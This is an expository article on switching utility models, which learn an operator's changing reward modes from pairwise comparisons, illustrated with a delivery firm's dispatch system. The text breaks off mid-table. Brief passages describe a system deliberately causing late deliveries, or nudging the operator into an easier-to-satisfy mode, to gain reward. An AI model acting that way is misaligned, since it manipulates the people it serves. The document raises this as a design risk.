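# Modelling an operator's changing objectives with switching utility models

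## Why a reward learned once can stop matching the operator

A switching utility model mathematically describes someone whose objectives change. It assumes that a person or organisation is always in one of a few states, each with its own way of scoring outcomes, and it includes a rule that predicts moves between states. In artificial intelligence, it is meant to stop a system from serving an old objective after its operators have adopted a new one. The most fully developed version is the "reward dynamics" model for self-driving cars in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019).

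The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and whose objectives the system should serve. A *mode* is one of the states the operator can be in, each with its own reward function. Basu and colleagues give the example of a driver stuck behind a slow car, who grows impatient and temporarily cares more about getting ahead and less about keeping clear of other vehicles. The road and the available manoeuvres have not changed, but the driver now ranks the manoeuvres differently.

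### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher the more the operator wants that outcome. Engineers can sometimes write one by hand, such as the negative of the fuel bill. Most of what people want from a machine is hard to write as a formula, so engineers usually infer the reward from people's choices. In a *pairwise comparison*, a person picks the better of two options, such as two chatbot answers or two short videos of a car changing lanes. People often find this easier than giving each option a mark out of ten, and their answers tend to be more reliable, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

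Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the numbers produce the choices. The usual one is the *softmax choice rule*: a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the rule is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 2 between the rewards gives the better option a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives it 0.98. Statisticians call the two-option form the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the standard way to train the reward models behind chatbots, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To fit a reward function to recorded choices, a computer starts with a provisional function, calculates the probability that the rule gives to each choice, and adjusts the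 function until the whole record is as probable as possible. Developers then train or program the system to pursue outcomes that score well under the fitted function.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a learned score of 103 does not by itself mean that the operator strongly approves of an option. The formula also predicts that an operator whose objectives never change will sometimes pick the lower-scoring option. This lets the method tolerate human error, but it also means that any single surprising answer could be an error rather than a sign that the operator's objectives have changed.

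The formula contains no date. R(A) is the same number in March and in November, and once the fitting is over the developers commonly leave it alone. Lambert traces the habit to the origins of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in control problems, where engineers could take rewards to be stable; human preferences, by contrast, drift with experience. In work on moral decisions, too, the standard practice is to ask people for their preferences once, according to Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*

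### A dispatch system with two schedules

For example, a delivery firm might use a dispatch system that chooses a schedule each week. Schedule A is cheaper and schedule B is faster. The firm is the operator, and it has two modes.

| Mode | Score for A (cheaper) | Score for B (faster) | Chance the firm picks A | Chance the firm picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Speed | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

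Suppose that engineers collect the firm's comparisons during a spring of tight budgets. About 88 answers in 100 favour A, the fitting recovers a gap of 2, and the system runs schedule A every week. In autumn, a quicker rival starts taking customers and the firm moves into speed mode, but the system keeps choosing A. The firm now scores A at 1 and would score B at 3, so it loses 2 points a week, or 20 over ten weeks. The system still records a 3 every week. It now has a *stale reward*, which is a learned reward that was accurate when the system learned it but no longer matches what the operator wants.

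The system's calculation does not reveal the error. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call this being "confidently wrong". Their example is an assistant with a note in memory that its user likes Coke. The user now prefers Sprite, but the note is unambiguous, so the assistant never asks. They prove that if preferences can switch even once, an assistant that never takes correction after acting makes mistakes in proportion to the time that passes. One that revises its memory at the first error after each switch makes at most one mistake per switch. If a firm changes mode halfway through a fifty-week year, the first assistant would have 25 bad weeks and the second would have one.

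The second half of that result depends on corrections that reveal the right action, and the delivery firm's answers are less dependable. Even in economy mode, the firm picks B about one time in eight, so a system that changed its schedule at the first such answer would often abandon a reward that was still correct.

Developers often add a penalty during training that keeps a system close to a trusted earlier version. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI* that this penalty limits how far the system strays in pursuit of reward but does not fix a stale reward, one that no longer matches what the operator wants. They distinguish staleness from exploitation, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted. The dispatch system's problem is staleness, because it is still doing what its engineers trained it to do.

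Collecting more data over a longer period can make matters worse if the engineers still fit a single reward. Suppose 70 of every 100 comparisons come from economy weeks and 30 from speed weeks. The firm then picks A about 65% of the time overall, and the best single fit has a gap of 0.63 in A's favour. The system still runs A every week and is wrong in every speed week. With an even split, the gap falls to zero and the fitted reward shows no preference, although the firm has a strong preference every week. Basu and colleagues describe the same effect in driving, where a change of mode shows up as noise when the method fits one reward function.

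In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy language models lose when training ignores a change in preferences. They built training sets in which the source of the preferences changed at a known date, then compared methods that weight all the data equally with one that gives older answers less weight. Where most of the labels had flipped and the change came late in the record, the equal-weight methods were up to 20% less accurate. Automated reward models supplied the preferences, so the figure shows how much a clean, severe switch can reduce accuracy, not how often people switch like that.

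There is also some evidence from people. Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 participants, over several sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They trained a model of each participant on one session and tested it on later ones. Among the participants whose answers and apparent reasoning were least stable, the models' errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. The sessions spanned at most two weeks, which is a short time for a learned reward to become outdated.

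### Four kinds of change that look alike

If the firm starts choosing B after months of choosing A, it may have entered a temporary mode, such as wanting speed before the winter holidays and economy again in January. In that case the old reward is worth keeping, because it will apply again. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants tea when sleepy and Coke otherwise. An assistant that deleted the preference for Coke when it learned about the tea would be wrong whenever the user was not sleepy.

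The firm's priorities may instead change gradually. In this *preference drift*, the reward function changes little by little, and the gap between A and B shrinks, closes and then opens the other way. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, simulates both sudden and gradual change. For sudden change, it adds the highest and lowest possible scores and subtracts the old score, so on a scale from 1 to 3 a 3 becomes a 1, as in the delivery firm example. For gradual change, it shifts the preferences of 75% of users over the first three of ten training periods and then holds them at their new values. The reward earned by every method fell sharply during the shift. The paper leaves out drift that never ends, on the ground that real preferences settle. That seems fair for a person's taste in films, but less obviously so for a company in a market that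 keeps changing.

A third possibility is that the firm has adopted a new objective for good, perhaps because it has signed a contract that guarantees next-day delivery. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a study of personal assistants that learn which skills each user prefers, tests a permanent change by redrawing every user's preferences at round 250, which makes the statistics from the first half of the run worthless. A permanent change may also introduce something that no existing mode covers, such as a cap on emissions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) criticizes methods that rely on a set of reward models fixed in advance, because they have trouble accommodating later changes. The same criticism applies to switching utility models, since one with only economy and speed modes has no mode for emissions.

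The answers may also be noisy even though the firm's objectives have not changed. The softmax rule already predicts a B in about 12% of economy weeks, and haste, fatigue and clerical error add more noise. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* tests noise separately from lasting change by reversing 20% of the feedback at random. Learning slowed, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. If 20% of the delivery firm's recorded answers were reversed in the same way, the share of B answers in economy mode would rise from 12% to 27%, even if the firm's preferences stayed the same.

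The table uses the softmax rule to show how much these cases overlap. It gives the expected share of weeks in which the firm picks A, for each ten-week block of a thirty-week period. In the drift row, the gap moves evenly from 2 in A's favour in week 1 to 2 in B's favour in week 30.

| What happened | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring modes: economy, speed, economy | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
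| Gradual drift | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Permanent new objective from week 11, scored as in speed mode | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Noisy answers only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The recurring mode and the permanent objective have identical rows through week 20, so no statistical method can separate them from those choices alone. The evidence has to come from earlier years' records, the calendar, or asking the firm. Drift is also hard to identify, because its middle block averages 0.50, and so would a firm that spent five of those ten weeks in each mode. These figures are averages, and a real block holds only ten choices, so a firm that never leaves economy mode will still pick B three or more times in about one block in nine.

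Each cause calls for a different response. If the system takes noise for a switch, it runs B while the firm still wants A, and loses 2 points a week, the same as it would with a stale reward. If it takes a seasonal mode for a permanent change and discards the economy reward, it must learn that reward again in January. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, people gave different answers to repeated questions often enough to cause problems for a model trained on them. Some participants relied on fewer and fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should arguably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. The choices looked the same either way, and the researchers concluded that a system cannot tell which explanation is right from choices without some record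 of people's reasons.

### From one reward to several

A model with several modes must also describe how the operator switches between them. The usual starting point is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. If a firm in economy mode has a 90% chance of staying there next week and a 10% chance of moving to speed, those figures hold whether it has been economising for a week or a year. The probabilities can be written as a matrix with a row for each present mode and a column for each next mode, and every row adds up to 1.

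An engineer who wants the dispatch system to keep up with the firm's changing objectives must first write down the modes, their rewards and what causes the firm to switch between them. The engineer then estimates these from the firm's comparisons or, if none have been collected, from records of its behaviour. Once in service, the system has to infer the firm's mode when the firm does not announce it, detect when a learned reward no longer matches the firm's objectives, and replace that reward. The system then has to be tested to see whether it follows a changed preference. Even if it passes, two problems remain. One is which mode's scores should count when a plan made in economy mode takes effect in speed mode, and the other is how to keep the system from nudging the firm into whichever mode is easier to satisfy.

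## Specifying modes, rewards and transition utilities

Basu and colleagues divide time into short periods and assume that a driver stays in one mode throughout each. At the end of a period, the driver either stays in that mode or switches to another, with a probability that depends on the current mode and on what has just happened on the road. The same scheme fits the delivery firm if each period is a week and the week's deliveries take the place of events on the road.

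### The parts of the model

The model describes every experience by a list of numbers called *features*. For driving, Basu and colleagues use the car's speed, its alignment with the road, and its closeness to other cars, to the road's edge and to the centre of a lane. They assume that the engineer knows the right features in advance, so that only the weights on them are unknown. If φ(x) stands for the features of an experience x, the *mode reward* of mode i and the *transition utility* of mode j are

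$$R_i(x) = w_i \cdot \phi(x) \qquad\qquad U_j(x) = \beta_j \cdot \phi(x)$$

Each score is a weighted sum of features. The weights w describe what the operator wants in a given mode. For example, a rushed driver might put more weight on speed than a calm one. The weights β describe which experiences tend to come before a given mode. Basu and colleagues call U the "mode-utility".

The *transition prior* G is the matrix of a Markov chain. Its entry G(i,j) is the probability of moving from mode i to mode j before considering recent experience. The designer writes G by hand, while the system learns w and β from people's answers. After an experience x, the probability of moving from mode i to mode j is

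$$P(i \to j \mid x) = \frac{G_{ij}\, e^{U_j(x)}}{\sum_m G_{im}\, e^{U_m(x)}}$$

The numerator multiplies the prior by the exponential of the transition utility, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. If all the transition utilities are equal, they cancel and G alone gives the probabilities. Only the differences between transition utilities matter, as with rewards.

A transition utility depends on the experience and the possible next mode, but not on the present mode. Any tendency to stay in the present mode must therefore come from G.

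*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) keeps this structure but allows other functions in place of the weighted sums. With a weighted sum, every extra percentage point of late deliveries multiplies the odds of a switch by the same factor. Modelling a firm that ignores lateness up to a contractual limit of 5% and then reacts sharply requires a function whose slope changes at the limit, or an extra feature that marks a breach of it.

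### What different priors assume

If every entry of G is the same, the operator can move from any mode to any other, and the next mode depends only on the last period's experience, not on the present mode. Basu and colleagues recommend this prior for modes that are categories with no natural order.

If G is the identity matrix, the operator never leaves the starting mode. The transition utilities have no effect, because the exponential for every switch is multiplied by zero. The model then describes an operator with one fixed reward, and the system only has to infer which one it is.

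A *band matrix* has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it, so the operator can move only between neighbouring modes. Basu and colleagues suggest it for modes that form a sequence, such as defensive, neutral and offensive driving. It might look like this:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

A defensive driver must then spend at least one period in neutral before turning offensive, however extreme the provocation. A designer who thinks the direct jump is unlikely but possible should enter a small number such as 0.001 instead of zero, so that a strong enough experience can still cause it.

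The system also needs an initial probability for each mode. Basu and colleagues use the *stationary distribution* of G, the share of time that an operator following G alone would spend in each mode in the long run. They point out that equal probabilities, though simpler, are wrong if G makes some mode hard to reach. A firm that left economy after 10% of its weeks there, and speed after 30% of its weeks there, would spend three quarters of its time in economy. Some matrices have several stationary distributions (every distribution is stationary for the identity matrix), and the designer then has to choose one using knowledge of the field.

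In their experiments, Basu and colleagues simplify G further. The designer decides only which moves are possible, and all possible moves from a mode get equal entries. With two modes, every entry is one half, so given the same experience, an aggressive driver is no more likely than a calm one to be aggressive in the next period. This keeps the calculation simple but poorly describes a firm whose priorities last for months.

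### Late deliveries and the switch to speed

Basu and colleagues illustrate a transition with the example of a calm driver who sees another car suddenly cut in front. The driver thinks that driving more aggressively would have left too small a gap for the other car, and becomes aggressive. The driver might also stay calm, so the model gives a probability of switching instead of a fixed rule.

For the delivery firm, the equivalent is a week of late deliveries. Research on organisations gives some reason to expect the firm to react. According to *Aspiration Adaptation*, a study of how firms adjust their targets, managers turn their attention to a dimension of performance when the firm falls short of its target for it. *Causality rules* (Mazzelli et al., 2019) likewise describes missed targets as a trigger for a strategic response. Neither gives numbers for a transition utility, so the ones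 here are only illustrative.

Suppose that G keeps the firm in its present mode with probability 0.9, and that L is the share of the week's deliveries that arrived late. Speed has a transition utility of 4L, and economy has a fixed transition utility of 1. If the firm is in economy mode, its chance of moving to speed is

$$P(\text{economy} \to \text{speed}) = \frac{0.1\, e^{4L}}{0.1\, e^{4L} + 0.9\, e^{1}}$$

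The second term in the denominator is always 0.9 × 2.718 = 2.446. With no late deliveries, the numerator is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the chance is 0.1 / 2.546, or about 4%. With half of them late, the numerator is 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739, and the chance is 0.739 / 3.185, or 23%. With all of them late, the chance is 5.460 / 7.906, or 69%. The table also includes the opposite move, which uses the same utilities.

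| Share of deliveries late | Chance of leaving economy for speed | Chance of leaving speed for economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 23% |
| A quarter | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 23% | 4% |
| All | 69% | 1% |

When a quarter of deliveries are late, the two transition utilities are equal, so the probability of switching is the prior's 10% in both directions. The prior is strong enough that the probability of switching to speed passes 50% only when about 80% of deliveries are late.

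Using the stationary distribution of G for the starting mode also has a weakness, as these figures show. G is symmetric between the two modes, so each gets a starting probability of one half. But if 10% of deliveries are late every week, the firm switches out of economy in about 6% of the weeks it spends there and out of speed in about 17%, so it spends only about a quarter of its time in speed.

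The 69% is a forecast of what the firm will do and doesn't measure whether the switch would be good for the firm. Late deliveries raise the transition utility of speed even though the firm dislikes them in both modes. A system that treated transition utility as a reward would make deliveries late on purpose. Basu and colleagues blur this difference in their account of the driver by assuming that people switch to the mode they think would have served them better. Some drivers may reason this way, but the formula applies equally to a driver who switches out of anger and regrets it an hour later. A firm might also switch to speed in a panic after a snowstorm that would have made deliveries late under any schedule.

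Even if designers leave transition utilities out of the reward, the system can still have an incentive to influence the firm. If it can get more reward in speed mode, it gains from a switch to that mode unless the designers cancel the gain with a *compensation payment*, an amount added to the reward when the mode changes.

### Choosing the number of modes

Most models of this general type have two modes, and their designers rarely explain why, as *Gradient boosting in Markov-switching generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (2017) observes. Basu and colleagues also use two in their experiments. Having few modes does make a model easier to estimate. With five driving features, a two-mode model has 15 weights to learn and a four-mode model has 35. If engineers also estimate the transition probabilities from records, two modes require 2 probabilities and five modes require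 20, many of them for transitions that seldom happen. *SERUM* (2026), which builds Markov models of users from videos of their work, merged similar states. This helped the Markov model more than it helped a baseline that always guessed the most common state, because fewer states left fewer gaps in the transition matrix.

Too few modes force the model to average objectives that the operator never holds at the same time. One way to choose the number of modes is to fit models of several sizes and compare them with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalizes every parameter. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) tests how well this works. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose current state an observer must infer from data. The researchers simulated an animal with two modes of movement and, in most cases, the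 same 0.9 and 0.1 transition probabilities as the delivery firm. They added one complication at a time, then fitted models that ignored it. Each case had 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 observations.

| What the fitted models ignored | Datasets where BIC chose two modes | Datasets where BIC chose more than two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Unusual pattern in how long a mode lasts | 0 | 100 |
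| Unusual spread of values in one mode | 0 | 100 |
| Switches that depend on the last two modes | 2 | 98 |
| Gradual movement within each mode | 5 | 95 |
| Switches that depend on the time of day | 14 | 86 |
| A few extreme measurements | 30 | 70 |
| Differences between individual animals | 79 | 21 |

When the model left something out, BIC usually selected an extra mode to compensate. A score that favours clearly distinct modes did better in most cases, but it can miss real modes that look alike. The researchers advise choosing a plausible range for the number of modes in advance, inspecting each fitted model, checking what it fails to explain, and then using the scores alongside expert knowledge to make the final choice. They accept that an extra mode may be harmless if the only aim is to forecast. In a switching utility model, however, each mode has a reward function, so an extra mode could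 lead a dispatch system to plan for an objective that the firm has never had.

Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, offer a way to check whether the fitted modes are really different. If p(i) is the share of time spent in mode i, and S(i,j) is the similarity of modes i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, the effective number of modes is

$$K = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, S_{ij}}$$

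Suppose a fitted model of the firm has an economy mode that covers half the weeks and two speed modes that cover a quarter each. If all three are completely different, the effective number is 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or 2.67. If the two speed modes are identical, it falls to exactly 2, the same as if the engineer had merged them. Khalil and Leung fit increasingly large models and use the growth of this number to decide where to stop. On trading data for Microsoft shares, their method chose 15 modes, while BIC chose 30, the largest number they tried. This result shows that BIC gave no useful stopping point, but it does not show that 15 is right, because nobody knows the true number for such data.

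Another test is whether an extra mode improves predictions on unseen data. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, chose three modes for mice in a maze (seeking water, returning home and exploring), partly because the gains levelled off from four modes onwards. Even two modes can be hard to justify. When Basu and colleagues fitted two modes to each of ten people, the average rewards under the two differed by only 6% to 12%, which made the transitions between them fairly unimportant. They suspect the difference was small because their driving simulation was not realistic enough to make people angry.

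A single list of modes becomes unwieldy if an operator has several preferences that change separately. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of assistants whose users change their minds, describes each user by a set of preferences, each with a short list of possible values. Six preferences with three values each make 729 combinations, which is too many to treat as modes. If a firm's views on speed, packaging and emissions change independently, a small model for each will work better than one large model.

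### What makes the operator switch

In many models of hidden modes, switches between modes do not depend on experience. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a version from 1999 in which the environment moves at random among a few modes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the chance of each move also depends only on the current mode. A switching utility model behaves the same way if the designer makes all the transition utilities equal. This suits a firm whose priorities depend on interest rates or the decisions of a parent company, and it leaves no transition weights to learn.

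*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) calls change "passive" when past actions have no influence on it. The delivery firm's changes are unlikely to be passive, since the cheaper schedule probably causes more late deliveries, which make a switch to prioritising speed more likely. If the designer leaves late deliveries out of the model, it will treat a switch that the dispatch system helped to cause as random.

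A feature can also represent an outside event, for example by equalling 1 in December and 0 otherwise. In *Beyond States*, Friese, Kruff and colleagues (2026) modelled people using search engines, comparing fixed transition probabilities with ones that depended on features such as a result's rank, the time spent and the number of earlier clicks. The features made the simulated behaviour more realistic, but different features helped for different kinds of search. A designer should therefore expect to choose features separately for each operator.

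The operator can also announce the change. *TransMem* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, stores each stated change as a link from the old preference to the new one. In one example, a user who liked short morning workouts asks for longer evening sessions after their work schedule changes. The system can act on such a statement at once instead of waiting for evidence of the change. In a simulated tutoring test in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), the assistant could react to a student's new preference only one turn late, because the student's reply was the first sign of it.

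If an instruction is clear and comes from someone entitled to give it, the designer should have the system set the mode directly. The instruction could instead enter the formula as a feature that adds, say, 6 to the transition utility of speed. But after a week with no late deliveries, the firm's chance of leaving economy would then be only 94%, despite the explicit order. Transition utilities are still useful for changes that nobody announces.

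### How much history a switch depends on

With the firm's prior and equal transition utilities, the chance that a mode lasts exactly n weeks is 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The average length is ten weeks, but the most likely length is one week, which is implausible for a firm that reviews its priorities every quarter. A *semi-Markov* model avoids this problem by drawing a duration whenever the operator enters a mode, but it requires more computation. The designer could also add a feature for the time since the last review.

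Experience can build up as well. If 30% of deliveries are late for five weeks running, the formula gives the firm a 12% chance of leaving economy after the first week, and the same 12% after the fifth if it is still there. A real firm would probably be losing patience. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, replace the latest experience with a running total in which older experiences count for less. If each week counts for 80% as much as the week after it, the speed utility in the firm's fifth week rises from 1.2 to

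$$1.2 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096) = 4.03$$

and the chance of leaving economy rises from 12% to 70%.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that their running total contains everything from the past that matters for planning, so a model that includes the total in its current state needs to look back only one step. Friese and colleagues make the same point about features that record earlier clicks. The designer still has to know what to add up, unless the model learns this from data, as Sheng and colleagues' model does for a simulated traveller with a hidden frustration counter.

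### When a drifting reward fits better

Using modes means assuming that the operator's objectives fall into a few distinct groups. If the firm instead drifts gradually from the economy mode's scores to the speed mode's, it is indifferent between the schedules halfway through. The two modes score the schedules 2 apart, in opposite directions, so each is wrong by 2 at that point. Five evenly spaced modes with a band matrix would cut the largest error to 0.5, but there would be many more weights to learn.

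A drifting model keeps one set of weights and lets them change a little in each period. It suits an operator whose objectives change slowly and do not return to old ones, but it tracks jumps poorly. If the gap can move by at most 0.2 a week, the model needs 20 weeks to follow the firm from economy to speed before the holidays, and another 20 to follow it back. A switching model keeps both rewards and only has to infer which one applies.

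Sheng and colleagues object to modelling rewards as drifting, arguing that animals switch abruptly between strategies. Their mice do seem to have had distinct goals, and an earlier method that assumed smooth change also found them. But those goals, water and home, were in different parts of a maze, whereas a firm can settle on any compromise between cost and speed.

Drift and switching can also occur together, as when a firm alternates between economy and speed while its standard for "fast" gradually shifts from three days to one. The designer can then let the rewards drift slowly within each mode. In the animal simulations, leaving this drift out of the model usually led BIC to select a false extra mode, so a mode that closely resembles another may be a sign of drift.

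## Learning the model from the operator's comparisons

After listing the firm's modes, an engineer still has to learn what the firm wants in each. The usual approach, asking for one comparison at a time and pooling the answers, fails for some operators no matter how many answers the engineer collects. Basu and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons in linked sequences and learn the mode rewards and transition utilities together.

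### Why isolated comparisons can fail

Suppose the delivery firm spends half its weeks in economy mode and half in speed mode. The engineers ask it to choose between schedules A and B once in each of many randomly chosen weeks, and record only the answer. The firm chooses A 88% of the time in economy mode and 12% of the time in speed mode, which averages to 50%, the same as for a firm that is always indifferent between the schedules. Collecting more answers makes the 50% estimate more precise but doesn't help the engineers tell the two firms apart.

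Two questions in the same week separate these firms, because the mode stays the same for both. The two-mode firm answers A twice with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.881^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.119^2) = 0.395$$

| Firm | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half economy, half speed | 39.5% | 21% | 39.5% |

Twenty such weeks would usually be enough to tell the two-mode firm from the indifferent one. If the engineers infer two modes whenever at least 14 of the 20 pairs match, they will be wrong about 6% of the time if the firm is indifferent and 11% of the time if it has two modes.

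*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general form of this result for groups of people with stable but differing preferences. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the lasting part of the disagreement equals the covariance between two answers from the same person. Single anonymous answers are not enough to determine it. The argument also applies to a mode in place of a person, if the mode lasts for both questions. The covariance is then 0.58 for the two-mode firm and zero for the indifferent one.

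A 50% split can also arise because the firm often has no preference but is required to choose. Repeating the question does not distinguish this from ordinary noise, but a "no preference" button does. Saravanan and colleagues simulated noise, lasting disagreement and forced choices, and matched the three cases so that single answers looked the same in each. A rule that used only single answers did little better than guessing at identifying the case. Only repeated questions combined with an option to abstain reliably identified all three.

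The proof assumes that the two answers are related only through the person's underlying preferences. A manager who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency breaks this assumption. An indifferent firm with such a manager would answer A twice in half of all weeks, and would look as if it had two sharply opposed modes. Asking two different questions about the same trade-off between cost and speed is safer.

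### What pairs of options can and cannot identify

In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) prove a theorem about a *mixture* of two choice models, in which a hidden coin toss before every choice determines which of two sets of scores applies. They construct two different 50–50 mixtures, and one ordinary model with a single set of scores, that all give each option a 50% chance of being chosen in every possible pair. Basu and colleagues cite this theorem when they write that pairwise comparisons can teach a system "only unimodal" rewards, meaning a single fixed reward function, but the theorem covers only this kind of mixture.

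Their construction also applies to the delivery firm if the firm has a third schedule, C. The table lists three possible firms and their scores for A, B and C, in that order.

| Firm | Scores in one mode | Scores in the other mode | Any pair | Chance of picking C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always indifferent | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 50–50 | 33% |
| A and B rise and fall together | 4, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 50–50 | 43% |
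| A rises when B falls | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, 2 | 50–50 | 12% |

No number of isolated pairwise answers can distinguish these firms. The theorem therefore shows that no method is guaranteed to recover every two-part mixture from pairs alone when a new coin toss decides which part produces each answer. It does not show that pairs fail for most mixtures.

In principle, comparisons between pairs of options are usually enough to determine both sets of scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this for five or more options in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, apart from exceptions of measure zero. Scores drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of landing on an exception. However, the proof assumes that the exact probability of every choice is known, and learning the scores of a firm close to an exception could take an enormous number of answers. The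 result also doesn't cover the case of only two schedules, because one observed percentage cannot determine two sets of scores and how often each applies.

Chierichetti and colleagues let each option have an unrelated score, whereas Basu and colleagues compute scores from a few features. Features reduce the number of unknowns but do not remove the problem. If an operator has two equally common modes with exactly opposite weights, a reward gap of d in one mode is −d in the other. The two softmax probabilities then add up to 1, so their average is 50% for every pair of options. Bıyık's thesis also calls extending pairwise methods to several modes impossible, but explains that this means one can construct cases where they fail, which is closer to the theorem.

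Offering more options at once adds information. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that choices from pairs and triples identify every 50–50 mixture. Pairs and triples are not always enough for unequal mixtures. They describe two mixtures, each with a two-thirds weight on one component, that produce the same choice probabilities on every set of up to three options but differ on a set of four. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, shows that with choices from sets of every size, again only a negligible set of mixtures cannot be identified.

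### Linking answers to modes

An engineer can also keep using pairwise comparisons and record which answers belong together. The method in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) takes several comparisons at a time from the same part of the mixture. It first works out the pairwise percentages for each part, then fits scores to them. Chierichetti and colleagues call such data "more powerful and less realistic" than the single choices they study. That description fits anonymous shoppers, but an engineer who works with one firm can ask it several questions in a week.

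Without any such link, it is harder to learn the preferences of people who differ in more complicated ways. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers M-estimators, a broad class of methods that fit a model by minimizing an average error over the data. It proves that, without information about who gave each answer, none of them can reliably estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person.

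A ranking links several choices automatically. Someone who ranks six clips picks the best of six, then the best of the remaining five, and so on, presumably in one mode throughout. Bıyık used rankings to teach reward functions with several modes to a simulated lunar lander and a robot arm that puts a banana on a shelf. In the lander study, with 24 people, 9 or 10 ranking questions that an algorithm selected for their information gave the same accuracy as 15 random ones. So people can supply this sort of data, but the modes were two tasks that each participant was trying to teach or, for the robot arm, two people whose answers the researchers pooled. Nobody changed mode in response to events, and the method learns how common each mode is but not what triggers it.

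Dates can also link the operator's answers. The method that Son and colleagues propose lets each option's reward change over time, gradually or all at once, and limits only the total change. It estimates the latest reward by giving older answers exponentially less weight. This works with isolated comparisons, as long as each has a date, and doesn't require deciding how many modes exist. The drawback is that the method loses information about modes that will return. If each week's answers count for 90% as much as the next week's, answers from six months ago count for about 6%, so in January the firm's system gives almost no weight to answers from last winter's economy mode.

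### Hierarchical queries

Basu and colleagues link each answer to the experience that came just before it. Their *hierarchical query* is a short sequence of driving clips:

1. The driver watches a context clip, which requires no answer.
2. The driver compares two clips, both of which continue from the end of the context clip.
3. The driver compares two more clips, both of which continue from the end of the clip just chosen.

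In their example, a white car pushes in front of the driver's orange car, and the driver chooses to slow down and make room. Braking annoys the driver, who therefore prefers to block the next car that tries to merge. Because the queries come in sequence, the two choices are evidence that the first event changed what the driver wanted. They would look like noise if the queries were separate.

The driver arrives in an unknown mood, perhaps because of the previous query, but Basu and colleagues assume that the next mode depends only on the current experience. They therefore also treat the context clip as a reset. This is a strong assumption about a short simulated clip, and their experiments did not test it separately.

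For the delivery firm, the context could be a report on a week in which half the deliveries were late. The manager would choose a schedule for the following week, read a report on how it went, and choose again. The engineers could invent these reports quickly, but they would then be measuring how the manager reacts to fictional events. Using reports on real weeks would take much longer.

### Adding up the possible modes

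Nobody observes the modes during a query, so the learner has to consider every sequence of modes that could have produced the answers. Let x₀ be the context, x₁ the option that the operator chose first, a₁ and a₂ the two answers, and m₀, m₁ and m₂ the modes during the context and the two comparisons. With w for the reward weights and β for the transition weights, the probability of the answers is

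$$P(a_1,a_2 \mid w,\beta)=\sum_{m_0,m_1,m_2} P(m_0)\,P(m_0\to m_1\mid x_0)\,P(a_1\mid m_1)\,P(m_1\to m_2\mid x_1)\,P(a_2\mid m_2)$$

Each term is the probability of one sequence of modes multiplied by the probability of the answers under that sequence. Two modes give eight terms, but five modes and six comparisons would give 78,125.

Suppose the firm has a week with half its deliveries late, picks B, has a week with no late deliveries, and picks B again. With the transition figures from the earlier example and even odds for the starting mode, the firm has a 40% chance of being in economy at the first comparison and a 60% chance of being in speed. These probabilities already average over m₀, which leaves four possible sequences of modes across the two comparisons.

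| Modes at the two comparisons | Calculation | Probability |
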